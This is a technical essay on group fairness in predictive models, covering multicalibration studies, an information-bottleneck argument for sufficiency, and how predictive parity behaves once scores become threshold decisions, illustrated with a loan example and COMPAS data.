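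According to Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, learning a predictor with multicalibration error ε for a finite collection of groups takes about 1/ε³ examples in theory, so halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many. When there are few groups, an auditor can easily check a predictor that someone else trained by going through them. For some very large collections, even approximating the error is computationally intractable under standard assumptions, though learning a multicalibrated predictor remains feasible.

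### Plain training against special correction

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison so far in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*. They studied how often ordinary training already gives multicalibrated scores, and when a developer needs an algorithm designed to produce them. They ran such algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two image and two text datasets. For most datasets they defined between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, each with at least 0.5% of the people or items.

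Hansen and colleagues used two kinds of correction and tried many settings of each. One is the multicalibration algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. The other is a newer family of algorithms that treats finding and fixing errors as a two-player game. Both need data held back from training.

The table gives the worst-group smECE on tabular data, first after ordinary training and then after the better of the two corrections.

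| Prediction task | Neural network | Random forest | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000, California | 0.058 → 0.055 | 0.046 → 0.047 | 0.063 → 0.037 | 0.149 → 0.063 |
| Response to a bank's phone call | 0.046 → 0.039 | 0.038 → 0.031 | 0.053 → 0.039 | 0.197 → 0.039 |
| Credit card default | 0.061 → 0.049 | 0.051 → 0.049 | 0.056 → 0.049 | 0.137 → 0.049 |
| Mortgage approval, Texas | 0.092 → 0.065 | 0.088 → 0.047 | 0.101 → 0.040 | 0.165 → 0.059 |
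| Ten or more medical visits | 0.086 → 0.076 | 0.083 → 0.101 | 0.083 → 0.090 | 0.287 → 0.104 |

For the first three kinds of model, correction usually changed the error by about 0.01 and sometimes increased it. The mortgage data is the main exception. Hansen and colleagues found no statistically significant gain from correction for neural networks on tabular data, and conclude that models calibrated overall tend to be multicalibrated too.

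Even the small gains can be misleading. On credit card default, all four corrected models have the same error, 0.049, and the same accuracy, 78.1%. This is probably because the best setting gave all the data to the correction, which then started from a score of 0.5 for everyone instead of the trained model's scores. Predicting that nobody will default is just as accurate, since about 78% of customers don't, and the plain neural network was right 81.9% of the time. Like the lender's base-rate score, the corrected score is well calibrated but of little use for predicting who will default.

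Some of the remaining error is probably chance. The smallest group in the credit card data, married people over 60, has 225 members, of whom about 45 would be in the test set. In a sample of that size, a perfectly calibrated score as spread out as the Green applicants' would have an ECE of about 0.09. The worst-group ECE of the plain neural network, forest and logistic regression was between 0.10 and 0.12, so the real miscalibration may be much smaller than the published numbers.

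Naive Bayes did far worse. The theorem gives no reason to expect it to do well, because it never minimises the loss of its predictions. It treats the features as independent among people with the same outcome, so it counts correlated evidence twice and produces overconfident scores. Support vector machines (SVMs), which find a boundary between two classes, also did badly, with worst-group errors between 0.088 and 0.186. Hansen and colleagues treated the SVMs' yes-or-no outputs as probabilities of 1 and 0, so the overall ECE is the share of wrong decisions, as with the lender's all-or-nothing score. For example, on California incomes the SVM was right 78.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.216.

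Isotonic regression is much simpler than multicalibration and often works nearly as well for such models. It uses held-back data to adjust the scores to match observed outcome rates, without reversing the order of any two people or taking groups into account. On data about medical visits, it cut the worst-group error of naive Bayes from 0.287 to 0.122, compared with 0.104 for the better multicalibration algorithm. Most of the groups' miscalibration was therefore common to everyone.

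Two other patterns match the conditions of the theorem. Worst-group error was lower on the largest dataset than on the smallest, and lower for forests, which average many trees, than for single decision trees. A single tree can have very few people in a leaf, which makes the leaf's outcome rate unreliable. On medical visits, the smallest dataset (11,079 records), the error was 0.166 for single trees and 0.083 for forests. On California incomes, the largest (195,665 records), it was 0.059 for single trees and 0.046 for forests.

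The mortgage data show the effect of a model class that is too simple. Hansen and colleagues repeated their experiments with different groups, which for mortgages included those defined by loan type, supervising agency and whether there was a co-applicant. Plain logistic regression had a worst-group error of 0.168, while a plain random forest on the same data had 0.053. Correcting the logistic regression reduced its error to 0.026 and raised its accuracy from 82.7% to 86.2%, close to the forest's 86.8%. This is the kind of missed improvement described earlier, because a weighted sum of features couldn't express some pattern in the data and the correction captured it.

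### Images and text

Plain training left more room for improvement in larger networks. The table again gives the worst-group smECE, and its last column shows the better result from the two multicalibration algorithms.

| Task | Network | Plain training | Isotonic regression | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images | Vision transformer | 0.076 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| Tumours in tissue images | DenseNet-121 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.018 |
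| Hair colour in photographs | Vision transformer | 0.068 | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Hair colour in photographs | ResNet-50 | 0.028 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Toxic online comments | DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Positive product reviews | ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

Hansen and colleagues count the improvement from multicalibration as real in five of the six cases, all except ResNet-50. The absolute gains are modest, at most about 0.06. But each dataset has at least 200,000 items, so chance explains less of the error than it does in the credit card data.

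One reason may be that large networks can memorise their training data. Hansen and colleagues also suggest that the networks may not represent the relevant groups well enough internally to correct for them. Błasiok and colleagues' theorem on neural networks assumes that they can make such corrections.

Isotonic regression doesn't use group information, so comparing it with multicalibration helps separate general errors from group errors. For toxic comments, isotonic regression did better than either multicalibration algorithm, so DistilBERT's main error was common to all groups. On tissue images, isotonic regression didn't reduce DenseNet's error at all, but using group information removed more than half of it. The groups there are hospitals and individual slides, and the share of images with tumours ranges from under 1% on some slides to 93% on another. The network processes one small patch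 at a time, which makes the slide hard to identify. This resembles the missing group information in the theorem, although the evidence is indirect.

None of these networks had more than about 90 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence about how today's large language models would behave if used to score people.

### Why another study found larger errors

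Jin and colleagues measured the same worst-group smECE on six tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion about ordinary training. They first tried a simple repair, a linear model that only brings each group's average prediction close to the group's true average. They then applied their own correction, which uses small decision trees.

| Task | Plain model | Groups | Plain training | Group averages matched | Tree correction |
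|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | Linear SVM | 48 | 0.282 | 0.094 | 0.087 |
| Amount of income | Linear regression | 48 | 0.155 | 0.057 | 0.044 |
| Commuting time | Linear regression | 51 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Toxic online comments | DistilBERT | 8 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.025 |
| Type of skin lesion | ResNet-18 | 14 | 0.291 | 0.169 | 0.089 |
| Age from a photograph | ResNet-18 | 16 | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.021 |

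Both studies use worst-group smECE, so the choice of measure doesn't explain their disagreement. But it does affect how bad a given model looks. Jin and colleagues' main measure multiplies a group's error by the group's share of the population, so an error of 0.2 in a group with 1% of the people counts as 0.002. By that measure, the uncorrected model of commuting time was about as good as the corrected ones, even though correction more than halved its worst-group smECE.

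The choice of model explains much more. Jin and colleagues' first task uses the same 2018 Californian census data and $50,000 threshold as Hansen and colleagues' income task. On these data, Hansen and colleagues found a worst-group error of 0.135 for an SVM, which doesn't minimise a proper loss, and 0.046 for a random forest. Some of the gap between 0.135 and Jin and colleagues' 0.282 may come from the groups. Jin and colleagues had 48, including 30 occupations, while Hansen and colleagues had nine for this dataset, mostly defined by race, sex and age.

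The second task is a better test because linear regression does minimise squared loss, but the model probably failed because it lacked group information or could use an occupation only as a number on a scale. Least squares has the same averaging property as logistic regression. If an input marks the members of a group, their errors add up to zero in training, and with 50,000 training records the group's average on new data should be nearly right as well. Matching the group averages cut the error from 0.155 to 0.057, which could hardly have happened if the plain model already had an input for each of the 48 groups.

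In the skin lesion test, the training and test populations differ. Jin and colleagues trained the network on 12,413 images from one source and tested it on images from others. Low loss on images from one source doesn't ensure low loss on images from another, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the test images.

The age task has a more basic problem, and it provides very little evidence about ordinary training. Nine of its 16 groups are age bands, and age is what the network has to predict. No imperfect predictor can be calibrated within such groups. If it guesses 55 for a set of faces, everyone in the set from a band above 60 is older than the guess. In the loan example, this would be like grouping the people who repay and finding that the lender underestimates them. The correction also receives each person's age band as an input, which helps to explain how it reduced the squared loss from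 0.0051 to 0.0011.

The gap between the two studies is hardest to explain for toxic comments. Both trained DistilBERT on the same collection of about 448,000 comments, but Jin and colleagues found a worst-group error of 0.119, about twice the 0.060 that Hansen and colleagues found. The number of groups can't be the reason, because Hansen and colleagues' 13 groups include the same eight identities. Hansen and colleagues reshuffled the comments before dividing them into training and test sets, while Jin and colleagues kept the dataset's original division, in which the test comments may differ more from the training comments. Whatever the cause, seemingly small changes in procedure can give the same network very different group errors on the same task, so a developer can't rely on someone else's measurement.

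### Small and numerous groups

In *On Learning Fairness and Accuracy on Multiple Subgroups*, Shui, Xu and colleagues (2022) had earlier argued that Liu and colleagues' conclusion may fail for overparameterised models trained on many groups with few examples of each. Such models have enough parameters to memorise their training data. A group-blind model has the further problem, already described, that the best scores for people with the same features may differ from group to group.

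Training a separate model for each group doesn't solve this, because each model overfits its few examples. Shui and colleagues instead train a model for each group while pulling it towards a shared model, and then move the shared model closer to all the group models. On two text datasets, their method consistently improved sufficiency compared with the other methods they tested, with almost no loss of accuracy.

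Some groups are too small for any method to help, or for anyone to know whether it has. In their second set of groups for the medical data, Hansen and colleagues included one with 124 members out of 11,079. The worst-group error was then about 0.2 for plain neural networks, forests and logistic regressions, and correction made no clear difference. Only about 25 of the 124 people would be in the test set, and in the loan example, a perfectly calibrated score would show an ECE of about 0.12 in a sample that small. A real error is quite plausible, since 43% of the group had ten or more medical visits, compared with 17% overall, but 25 people are too few to show how much of the 0.2 is real.

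### Deployed systems

Prompted by Hansen and colleagues' results, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) ask in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* whether multicalibration is worth the training data a developer gives up for it. On the mortgage data, the answer depended on the goal. Neural networks had the lowest worst-group error when 40% of the data went to multicalibration and the highest accuracy when 10% did. Accuracy differed by about two points between the two splits.

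Holding back data is less of a problem at very large scale. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta has used on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million corrected predictions per second. Developers name the features they want to protect but don't have to list groups. In live tests, the method significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Platt scaling fits one S-shaped curve to everyone's scores, so the result suggests that correcting the population as a whole often left errors worth fixing. This comparison doesn't measure how well calibrated the models were before any correction.

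A deployed system can also be miscalibrated because its developers trained it to predict an outcome other than the one its users care about. Shui and colleagues cite an algorithm that American health services used to choose patients for extra care. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were at higher risk of severe illness than white patients, and the algorithm led to more referrals of white patients. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of care. Minimising a proper loss on cost pushes a score towards calibration for cost, but the theorem doesn't guarantee calibration for illness.

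## What does the information-bottleneck argument claim, and is it valid?

The theorem on excess risk is only part of the case that Tang and colleagues make. In one paragraph of their survey, they also give an argument from information theory. They offer no proof and leave some of the reasoning implicit. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A prediction should be an information bottleneck, which keeps as much as possible of what the features, including group membership, reveal about the outcome.
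2. If a prediction keeps all of that information, group membership can't add any, so outcome and group are independent given the prediction. This is sufficiency.
3. Unconstrained learning leads towards such predictions, so it can produce sufficiency as a by-product.
4. There is therefore no trade-off in principle between sufficiency and accuracy.
5. Any criterion incompatible with sufficiency must reduce accuracy, compared with unconstrained learning.

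Tang and colleagues write that training "can" produce sufficiency as a by-product, but that incompatible criteria will "necessarily" involve trade-offs. The second claim is much stronger and needs to be tested separately. Their definition allows the prediction to be a yes or no, which usually can't hold all the information in the features, so the analysis below is about scores.

### What an information bottleneck is

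Half of the 2,000 applicants in the loan example repay, so a lender who knows nothing about an applicant faces 1 bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss. A record with a repayment chance of 0.1 or 0.9 leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, and one with a chance of 0.4 or 0.6 leaves 0.971. Each of the four kinds of record covers a quarter of the applicants, so the average is 0.720 bits, and the records supply the other 0.280. Group membership alone supplies 0.049 bits, but it adds no information about repayment once the record is known, so no score can supply more than 0.280 bits.

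Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, looked for a general way to compress data without losing what matters. A transcript, for example, contains far less information than a sound recording but keeps the words. Their method replaces a signal X with a shorter description T. The user decides what matters by naming a second variable, Y, that T should still predict. The best T minimises

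I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the number of bits T keeps about the signal X, and I(T;Y) is the number it keeps about Y. Each bit about Y offsets β bits about X. T never contains more information about Y than about X, so when β is 1 or less, the best T puts everyone in a single class. As β grows, the best T becomes more detailed.

Tishby and colleagues also derive the form of the solution. It assigns a signal x to a class t at random, with probability

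p(t | x) = p(t) exp(−β D) / Z.

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the class's outcome probabilities from those of x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applicants with similar chances of repaying therefore tend to end up in the same class. Two applicants with exactly the same chance have the same probability of entering each class, whatever their group. This closely resembles sufficiency, which may be why Tang and colleagues say the bottleneck principle "aligns with" it.

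### Keeping all the information gives sufficiency

From here on, X means the features without group membership, A is the group, and T is a score calculated from X, A or both. Everything T reveals about the outcome must come from X and A, so the chain rule for mutual information gives

I(X,A;Y) − I(T;Y) = I(A;Y | T) + I(X;Y | A,T).

The left-hand side is the information lost in reducing a person's data to a score. The first term on the right is what group membership still reveals about the outcome once the score is known, the sufficiency gap measured in bits. The last term is what the features still reveal about the outcome among people with the same score in the same group.

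Neither term on the right can be negative, so the sufficiency gap can't exceed the information lost. If a score loses no information, sufficiency holds exactly. This part of the argument is valid regardless of how the model was trained.

The converse fails, because the base-rate score satisfies sufficiency exactly but keeps only 0.049 of the 0.280 bits. The missing 0.231 bits are all in the last term, because the records still separate good applicants from bad ones within each group. Liu and colleagues call such a score "pathological" for this reason.

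### Excess risk as lost information

Developers don't usually measure lost information, but they do minimise logarithmic loss, and the two are closely related. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) had already shown how to separate miscalibration from the rest of any strictly proper loss, meaning one that only the true probability minimises. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, divide the expected loss into miscalibration, information lost and a remainder that no score can avoid. With logarithmic loss in bits, the information lost is exactly the mutual information above. The unavoidable remainder is the loss of the Bayes-optimal score, 0.720 bits in the loan example. Subtracting it leaves

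excess risk = overall miscalibration + I(A;Y | T) + I(X;Y | A,T).

Overall miscalibration is the average divergence between the score and the outcome rate among everyone with that score. The table applies the formula to five scores for the loan applicants, with all quantities in bits.

| Score | Information kept | Overall miscalibration | Sufficiency gap | Lost within groups | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
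| True probability | 0.2800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident: 0.05, 0.3, 0.7, 0.95 | 0.2800 | 0.0312 | 0 | 0 | 0.0312 |
| Middle records merged: 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.2655 | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.0139 | 0.0145 |
| Base rate of the person's group | 0.0493 | 0 | 0 | 0.2307 | 0.2307 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.0493 | 0.2307 | 0.2800 |

The overconfident score loses no information, because each of its four values still identifies one kind of record.

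The formula recovers the theorem on unconstrained learning for logarithmic loss. Since no term is negative, low excess risk implies a small sufficiency gap in bits. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on differences in outcome rates:

average difference ≤ √(0.347 × excess risk in bits).

This is the theorem's bound on the sufficiency gap with a constant of 1. The same bound applies to the calibration gap, because miscalibration within groups equals overall miscalibration plus the sufficiency gap in bits. The calculation also tightens Liu and colleagues' bound for group-blind scores. In the example of two groups with identical features, the bound falls from 0.20 to 0.10, which is the actual gap. Liu and colleagues' bound is higher because they use Tao's inequality, which covers quantities from −1 to 1, whereas an outcome here is only 0 or 1.

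Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that adjusting a score after training can remove miscalibration but can't restore lost information. If Blue and Green applicants with the same score repay at different rates, applying the same adjustment to both groups will still give those applicants the same score. If the adjustment also keeps different scores different, the sufficiency gap in bits doesn't change.

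Training also doesn't necessarily reduce all the terms together. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, tracked calibration error and the remaining loss, which they call refinement error, while networks trained. The two reached their lowest points at different times, so stopping when total loss on held-out data was lowest minimized neither. They recommend stopping when refinement error is lowest and then recalibrating, which lowered test loss across several kinds of model. For a fixed set of features and groups, lower refinement error means less lost information, so this procedure should also tighten the limit on the sufficiency gap.

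### Compression can discard what group membership reveals

So far the argument has used only the term in the bottleneck objective that rewards keeping information about the outcome. The other term penalises every bit kept about the input, and this penalty can work against sufficiency.

Suppose the model can now use group membership in the earlier example, where the two groups have identical features. Recording an applicant's group takes 1 bit and supplies 0.029 bits about repayment. A noisier record takes less than 1 bit, but no version supplies more than 0.04 bits about repayment for each bit it keeps about the group. For any β up to 25, the best bottleneck therefore drops the group and gives everyone a score of 0.5, although 60% of one group and 40% of the other repay. An ordinary model given group membership and enough data would learn the two rates and satisfy sufficiency.

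In the loan example, the bottleneck violates sufficiency at every finite β. Tishby and colleagues' formula gives every kind of record some chance of entering every class, so each class mixes applicants with different chances of repaying. Blue applicants in a class are more likely than Green ones to have the better records, so they repay more often. The violation approaches zero only as β grows without limit.

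Tang and colleagues can avoid this problem by dropping compression from the argument. Their wording, that the prediction should "capture as much information as possible", suggests that they meant only to require keeping information. For a yes-or-no outcome, the true probability is a compact summary that loses no information about the outcome. For example, a loan applicant's record and group take 2.85 bits on average to describe and the score takes 2, yet each provides 0.280 bits about repayment. Without compression, the argument no longer needs the bottleneck, only the premise that training keeps nearly all the information about the outcome. That is a weaker form of the premise that excess risk is small.

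### Do trained networks behave like bottlenecks?

Tang and colleagues cite a 2015 paper in which Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that deep networks solve a bottleneck problem as they train. Two years later, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small networks went through two phases in training. Their layers first gained information about the labels and then, over a longer period, lost information about the inputs.

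Later studies disagree about whether the second phase, compression, occurs. According to a review in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026), one team found no compression in networks that use ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative values to zero, while another found it with ReLU on tasks where part of the input was irrelevant. The results also depend heavily on how researchers estimate mutual information, which is difficult for large layers. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the inconsistent findings to this difficulty. Compression may not be necessary for good predictions. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that ReLU networks without a compression phase still did well on new data, and proposes a revised theory to account for them.

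The best recent evidence for the bottleneck view comes from language models. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information a model's internal representations contain about the preceding text and about the text that follows. During the training of OLMo2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, both quantities rose at first. The model then slowly lost information about the preceding text and approached the limit of efficient compression. Smaller models compressed less successfully in this way.

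Even if this pattern holds generally, it doesn't establish sufficiency. A model at the limit of efficient compression uses few bits on irrelevant detail, but it may still lack much of the relevant information. Conklin and colleagues report that all their models stayed well below the point where representations hold all the information the input contains about the output. The guarantee of sufficiency depends on reaching that point or coming close. It also depends on the final score keeping the relevant information, which can be lost even when the internal layers still hold it.

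### What a sufficient score reveals about group

The total information that a score and an outcome together hold about group membership doesn't depend on which of the two comes first. The chain rule therefore gives

I(A;T) + I(A;Y | T) = I(A;Y) + I(A;T | Y).

Three of these terms measure violations of fairness criteria. I(A;T) is zero when independence holds, I(A;Y | T) when sufficiency holds, and I(A;T | Y) when separation holds. The remaining term, I(A;Y), depends only on the population and is 0.049 bits in the loan example.

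| Score | Independence gap | Sufficiency gap | Separation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.1536 | 0 | 0.1042 |
| Middle records merged | 0.1390 | 0.0006 | 0.0903 |
| Base rate of the person's group | 1 | 0 | 0.9507 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0 | 0.0493 | 0 |

If sufficiency holds, I(A;T) can't be smaller than I(A;Y), so the score must carry at least as much information about group membership as the outcome does. The true-probability score carries about three times as much, 0.154 bits compared with 0.049, even though it doesn't use group membership. The difference is its separation gap. For example, an applicant with a score of 0.9 has an 80% chance of being Blue, compared with 63% for an applicant known only to have repaid.

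The identity also sets a minimum information loss for independence. If the score is independent of group, the sufficiency gap must be at least 0.049 bits, and a score with a gap of that size loses at least that much information. The lender would therefore lose at least 0.049 of its 0.280 bits, and its excess logarithmic loss would be at least 0.049 bits. The identity alone sets no such minimum for separation. It also does not rule out a score with neither a sufficiency gap nor a separation gap. Ruling that out requires the argument from Bayes' rule, which depends on the outcome having only two values.

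### When criteria hold only in part

Hertweck and Räz (2022), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, used these measures to study whether improving one criterion helps another. They rewrite the sufficiency gap as

I(A;Y | T) = I(A;Y) + I(T;Y | A) − I(T;Y).

I(A;Y) is called the "legacy" term because no change to the model can affect it. The formula shows that a more informative score doesn't always have a smaller sufficiency gap. Suppose the lender replaces the base-rate score with the one that merges the two middle records. The score's information about repayment rises from 0.049 to 0.266 bits, but its information within groups rises by slightly more, so the gap rises from zero to 0.0006 bits. Low excess risk limits the size of the gap, but reducing the risk doesn't always narrow it.

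Hertweck and Räz then trained logistic regressions on the Adult data, the COMPAS data and a set of 1,000 German credit records, adding a penalty for one gap at a time. Penalising either the independence gap or the separation gap reduced both gaps. The two penalties lowered accuracy by similar amounts. Penalising the sufficiency gap reduced it only marginally and did not affect accuracy much. Hertweck and Räz suggest that ordinary training had already brought sufficiency close to its best level. This supports Tang and colleagues' view of sufficiency as a by-product, at least for logistic regression on these datasets. Sufficiency and separation did not generally improve together, although the sufficiency penalty seemed to help separation on the German data.

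Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, explain which gaps overlap. They divide the information about group membership into four parts, none of which can be negative:

- Redundant information is in both the prediction and the outcome. It counts towards the independence gap.
- Information unique to the prediction counts towards the independence and separation gaps.
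- Information unique to the outcome counts towards the sufficiency gap.
- Synergistic information appears only when someone knows both the prediction and the outcome. It counts towards the separation and sufficiency gaps.

A model has synergistic information if, for example, it approves only future repayers from one group and only future defaulters from the other. When the groups are the same size and half of each repays, neither approval nor repayment alone helps predict an applicant's group, but the two together identify it.

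For the true-probability score in the loan example, the sufficiency gap is zero, so the synergistic part and the part unique to the outcome must also be zero. The redundant part is 0.049 bits and the part unique to the score is 0.104 bits. Penalising the sufficiency gap can't help reduce either. The independence and sufficiency gaps share no parts, which is consistent with the finding that reducing one doesn't help reduce the other. Hamman and Dutta derive five theorems from this division, including that the independence and sufficiency gaps add up to I(A;Y) when separation holds. All five also follow from the simpler identity above, so the division is mainly useful for showing why two gaps move together or apart.

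They also trained neural networks on the Adult data with sex as the group, where I(A;Y) is 0.037 bits. The table shows the sum of the parts they report for four of the penalties.

| Penalty on | Independence gap | Separation gap | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Separation | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| Sufficiency | 0.033 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| All three | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.037 |

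Penalising all three gaps produced the largest sufficiency gap in the table. A network that made the same prediction for everyone would give exactly these numbers, so the combined penalties may have stopped the network from predicting anything useful. Hamman and Dutta report no accuracy figures that could settle this. They also report no results for a network trained without a penalty, so the experiment can't show whether sufficiency would have held without one. Even with a penalty on sufficiency alone, a gap of 0.019 bits remained, about half the information that sex provides about income in these data.

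## Does predictive parity still come free once scores become decisions?

A score that keeps all the information about the outcome satisfies sufficiency, but a yes-or-no decision usually keeps less. In the loan example, the true-probability score supplies 0.280 bits about repayment. A threshold of 0.5 turns the scores of 0.6 and 0.9 into a yes and the scores of 0.1 and 0.4 into a no, and the decision supplies only 0.189 bits. Knowing an applicant's group would restore 0.004 of the 0.091 bits lost, so the decision violates sufficiency. This small violation corresponds to the gap in success rates seen earlier, 77.1% for accepted Blue applicants and 70.0% for accepted Green ones.

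This rule accepts exactly the people who are more likely to repay than default, so no other rule makes as many correct decisions. Any rule with equal success rates must therefore make more mistakes. So the first half of Tang and colleagues' argument, that good prediction produces predictive parity, fails for these decisions. Better data or longer training wouldn't help, because the lender already knows every true probability.

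### One threshold, two success rates

A threshold sets the standard for the marginal applicant, the least promising person the lender still accepts. The success rate is an average over everyone accepted, so it also depends on how many people score far above the threshold. In the example, 57% of accepted Blue applicants score 0.9, compared with 33% of accepted Green applicants. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

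The size of the gap depends on where the threshold is:

| Scores accepted | Repay among accepted, Blue | Repay among accepted, Green | Repay among refused, Blue | Repay among refused, Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and above | 68.9% | 55.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.6 and above | 77.1% | 70.0% | 30.0% | 22.9% |
| 0.9 only | 90.0% | 90.0% | 45.0% | 31.1% |

Accepting only people who score 0.9 gives equal success rates across groups, because only one score is above the threshold. A lender that loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one would choose this rule anyway, so predictive parity of decisions doesn't reduce its profit.

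In *Fairness Metrics*, Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) give a similar example with two groups of 100 people and three scores that satisfy sufficiency. With a threshold of 0.49, the model selects 60 people from each group, but 67% of one group's selections succeed and 58% of the other's. Raising the threshold to 0.55 makes both success rates 75%, but the model then selects 40 people from one group and 20 from the other.

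Infra-marginality was a problem in discrimination research long before machine learning. The economist Gary Becker proposed an "outcome test", which compares the success rates of decisions across groups. If loans to a minority are repaid more often than loans to white borrowers, the lender is presumably holding the minority to a higher standard. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes this as one of the most popular empirical tests for discrimination, but it can easily mislead. In the loan example, it would suggest that the lender favours Green applicants, although everyone faces the same threshold.

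*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates the problem with police searches. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers. The outcome test, which compares these rates, would wrongly suggest bias against Black drivers.

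The error can also go the other way. In Raleigh, North Carolina, 16% of searches of Black drivers found contraband, compared with 13% for white drivers, which by the outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues estimated the search thresholds and found that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of contraband reached 6% and white drivers when it reached 9%. Their estimates depend on assumptions about how risk is distributed, since many combinations of thresholds and distributions could produce the same search and success rates.

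### The cheapest way to equalise success rates

The lender can equalise the two success rates by being stricter with Green applicants, more lenient with Blue ones, or both. Being stricter with Green costs the least. Suppose it keeps all 100 Green applicants at 0.9 and accepts only y of the 200 at 0.6. To match the Blue success rate, it needs

(90 + 0.6y) / (100 + y) = 540 / 700,

which gives y = 75. The lender could choose these 75 people by lottery, since their records give no reason to prefer one over another. It now refuses 125 more Green applicants, of whom 75 would have repaid and 50 would have defaulted. Correct decisions fall by 25, from 1,500 to 1,475 out of 2,000, and accuracy falls from 75% to 73.75%.

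The alternative is to lower the Blue success rate to 70% by accepting 167 of the 200 Blue applicants who score 0.4, which reduces accuracy to 73.3%. Any mix of the two approaches also reduces accuracy more than the lottery for Green applicants does.

The rule that loses the least accuracy is hard to recommend as a fairness measure. It cuts the number of Green applicants accepted from 300 to 175, while Blue acceptances stay at 700. A Green applicant who would repay now has a 64% chance of refusal, up from 43%. Every Blue applicant with a score of 0.6 gets a loan, but most Green applicants with the same score don't. The lender has introduced a double standard, yet the outcome test no longer detects a difference between the groups.

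### When the best rule refuses the best applicants

In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) worked out the general form of the most profitable decisions under predictive parity. Once the success rate among accepted applicants is fixed, so is the average expected profit from each. If that profit is positive, the lender earns the most by accepting as many people as possible at the chosen rate. When the chosen rate is higher than a group's base rate, the lender should refuse the group's least promising members. When it is lower, the lender should refuse the most promising ones, because they push the success rate too high.

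This can happen in the loan example. Suppose a good loan earns 7 and a bad one loses 3, so that without a constraint the lender accepts everyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.3. Suppose also that there are still 1,000 Green applicants but only 100 Blue ones, in the same proportions as before. Being stricter with Green applicants would now lose a lot of profit because there are so many of them. The most profitable rule with equal success rates therefore keeps the Green decisions unchanged, with a success rate of 55%, and lowers the Blue rate to match. It accepts all 60 Blue applicants whose chance of repaying is 0.1, 0.4 or 0.6, but only 17 of the 40 whose chance is 0.9.

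Baumann and colleagues found the same behaviour in simulated populations with these payoffs and base rates of 39% and 60%. A single threshold of 0.3 gave success rates of 51% and 63%. With groups of equal size, the best rule under predictive parity raised the threshold to 0.44 for the group with the lower base rate and cut it to 0.08 for the other. When the group with the higher base rate was a tenth as large as the other, the best rule accepted its members only if their chance of repaying was *below* 0.84. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), Baumann later questioned whether constraints that leave some subgroups significantly worse off are appropriate.

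They also trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data and considered three ways of weighing the mistakes. "Selected" here means detained, so the success rate is the share of detained people who reoffend.

| More serious mistake | Single best threshold | Reoffending among detained, white / non-white | Thresholds that equalise it, white / non-white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 65% / 68% | 0.52 / 0.49 |
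| Wrongful detention | 0.85 | 92% / 92% | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| Missed reoffender | 0.15 | 42% / 50% | 0.27 / 0.05 |

The same model almost satisfies predictive parity in the second row and clearly violates it in the third. Northpointe defended COMPAS on the grounds that people graded high-risk reoffended at the same rate in both groups, but whether that holds depends on the threshold as well as the score. In the third row, equalising those rates means detaining almost every non-white defendant while releasing more white ones.

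Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, give a check for when this kind of reversal can't happen. It compares the lowest success rate in any group under the best unconstrained decisions with the highest base rate in any group. If the success rate is at least as high, the most accurate rule under predictive parity is a threshold for each group, with a lottery at the threshold if necessary. The original loan example passes, since 70% is higher than 63%. With a threshold of 0.3 it fails, because the Green success rate is only 55%. They also prove that if the check fails and the group with the lower success rate is a large enough majority, no threshold rule can be the most accurate. They recommend choosing another fairness criterion whenever the check fails.

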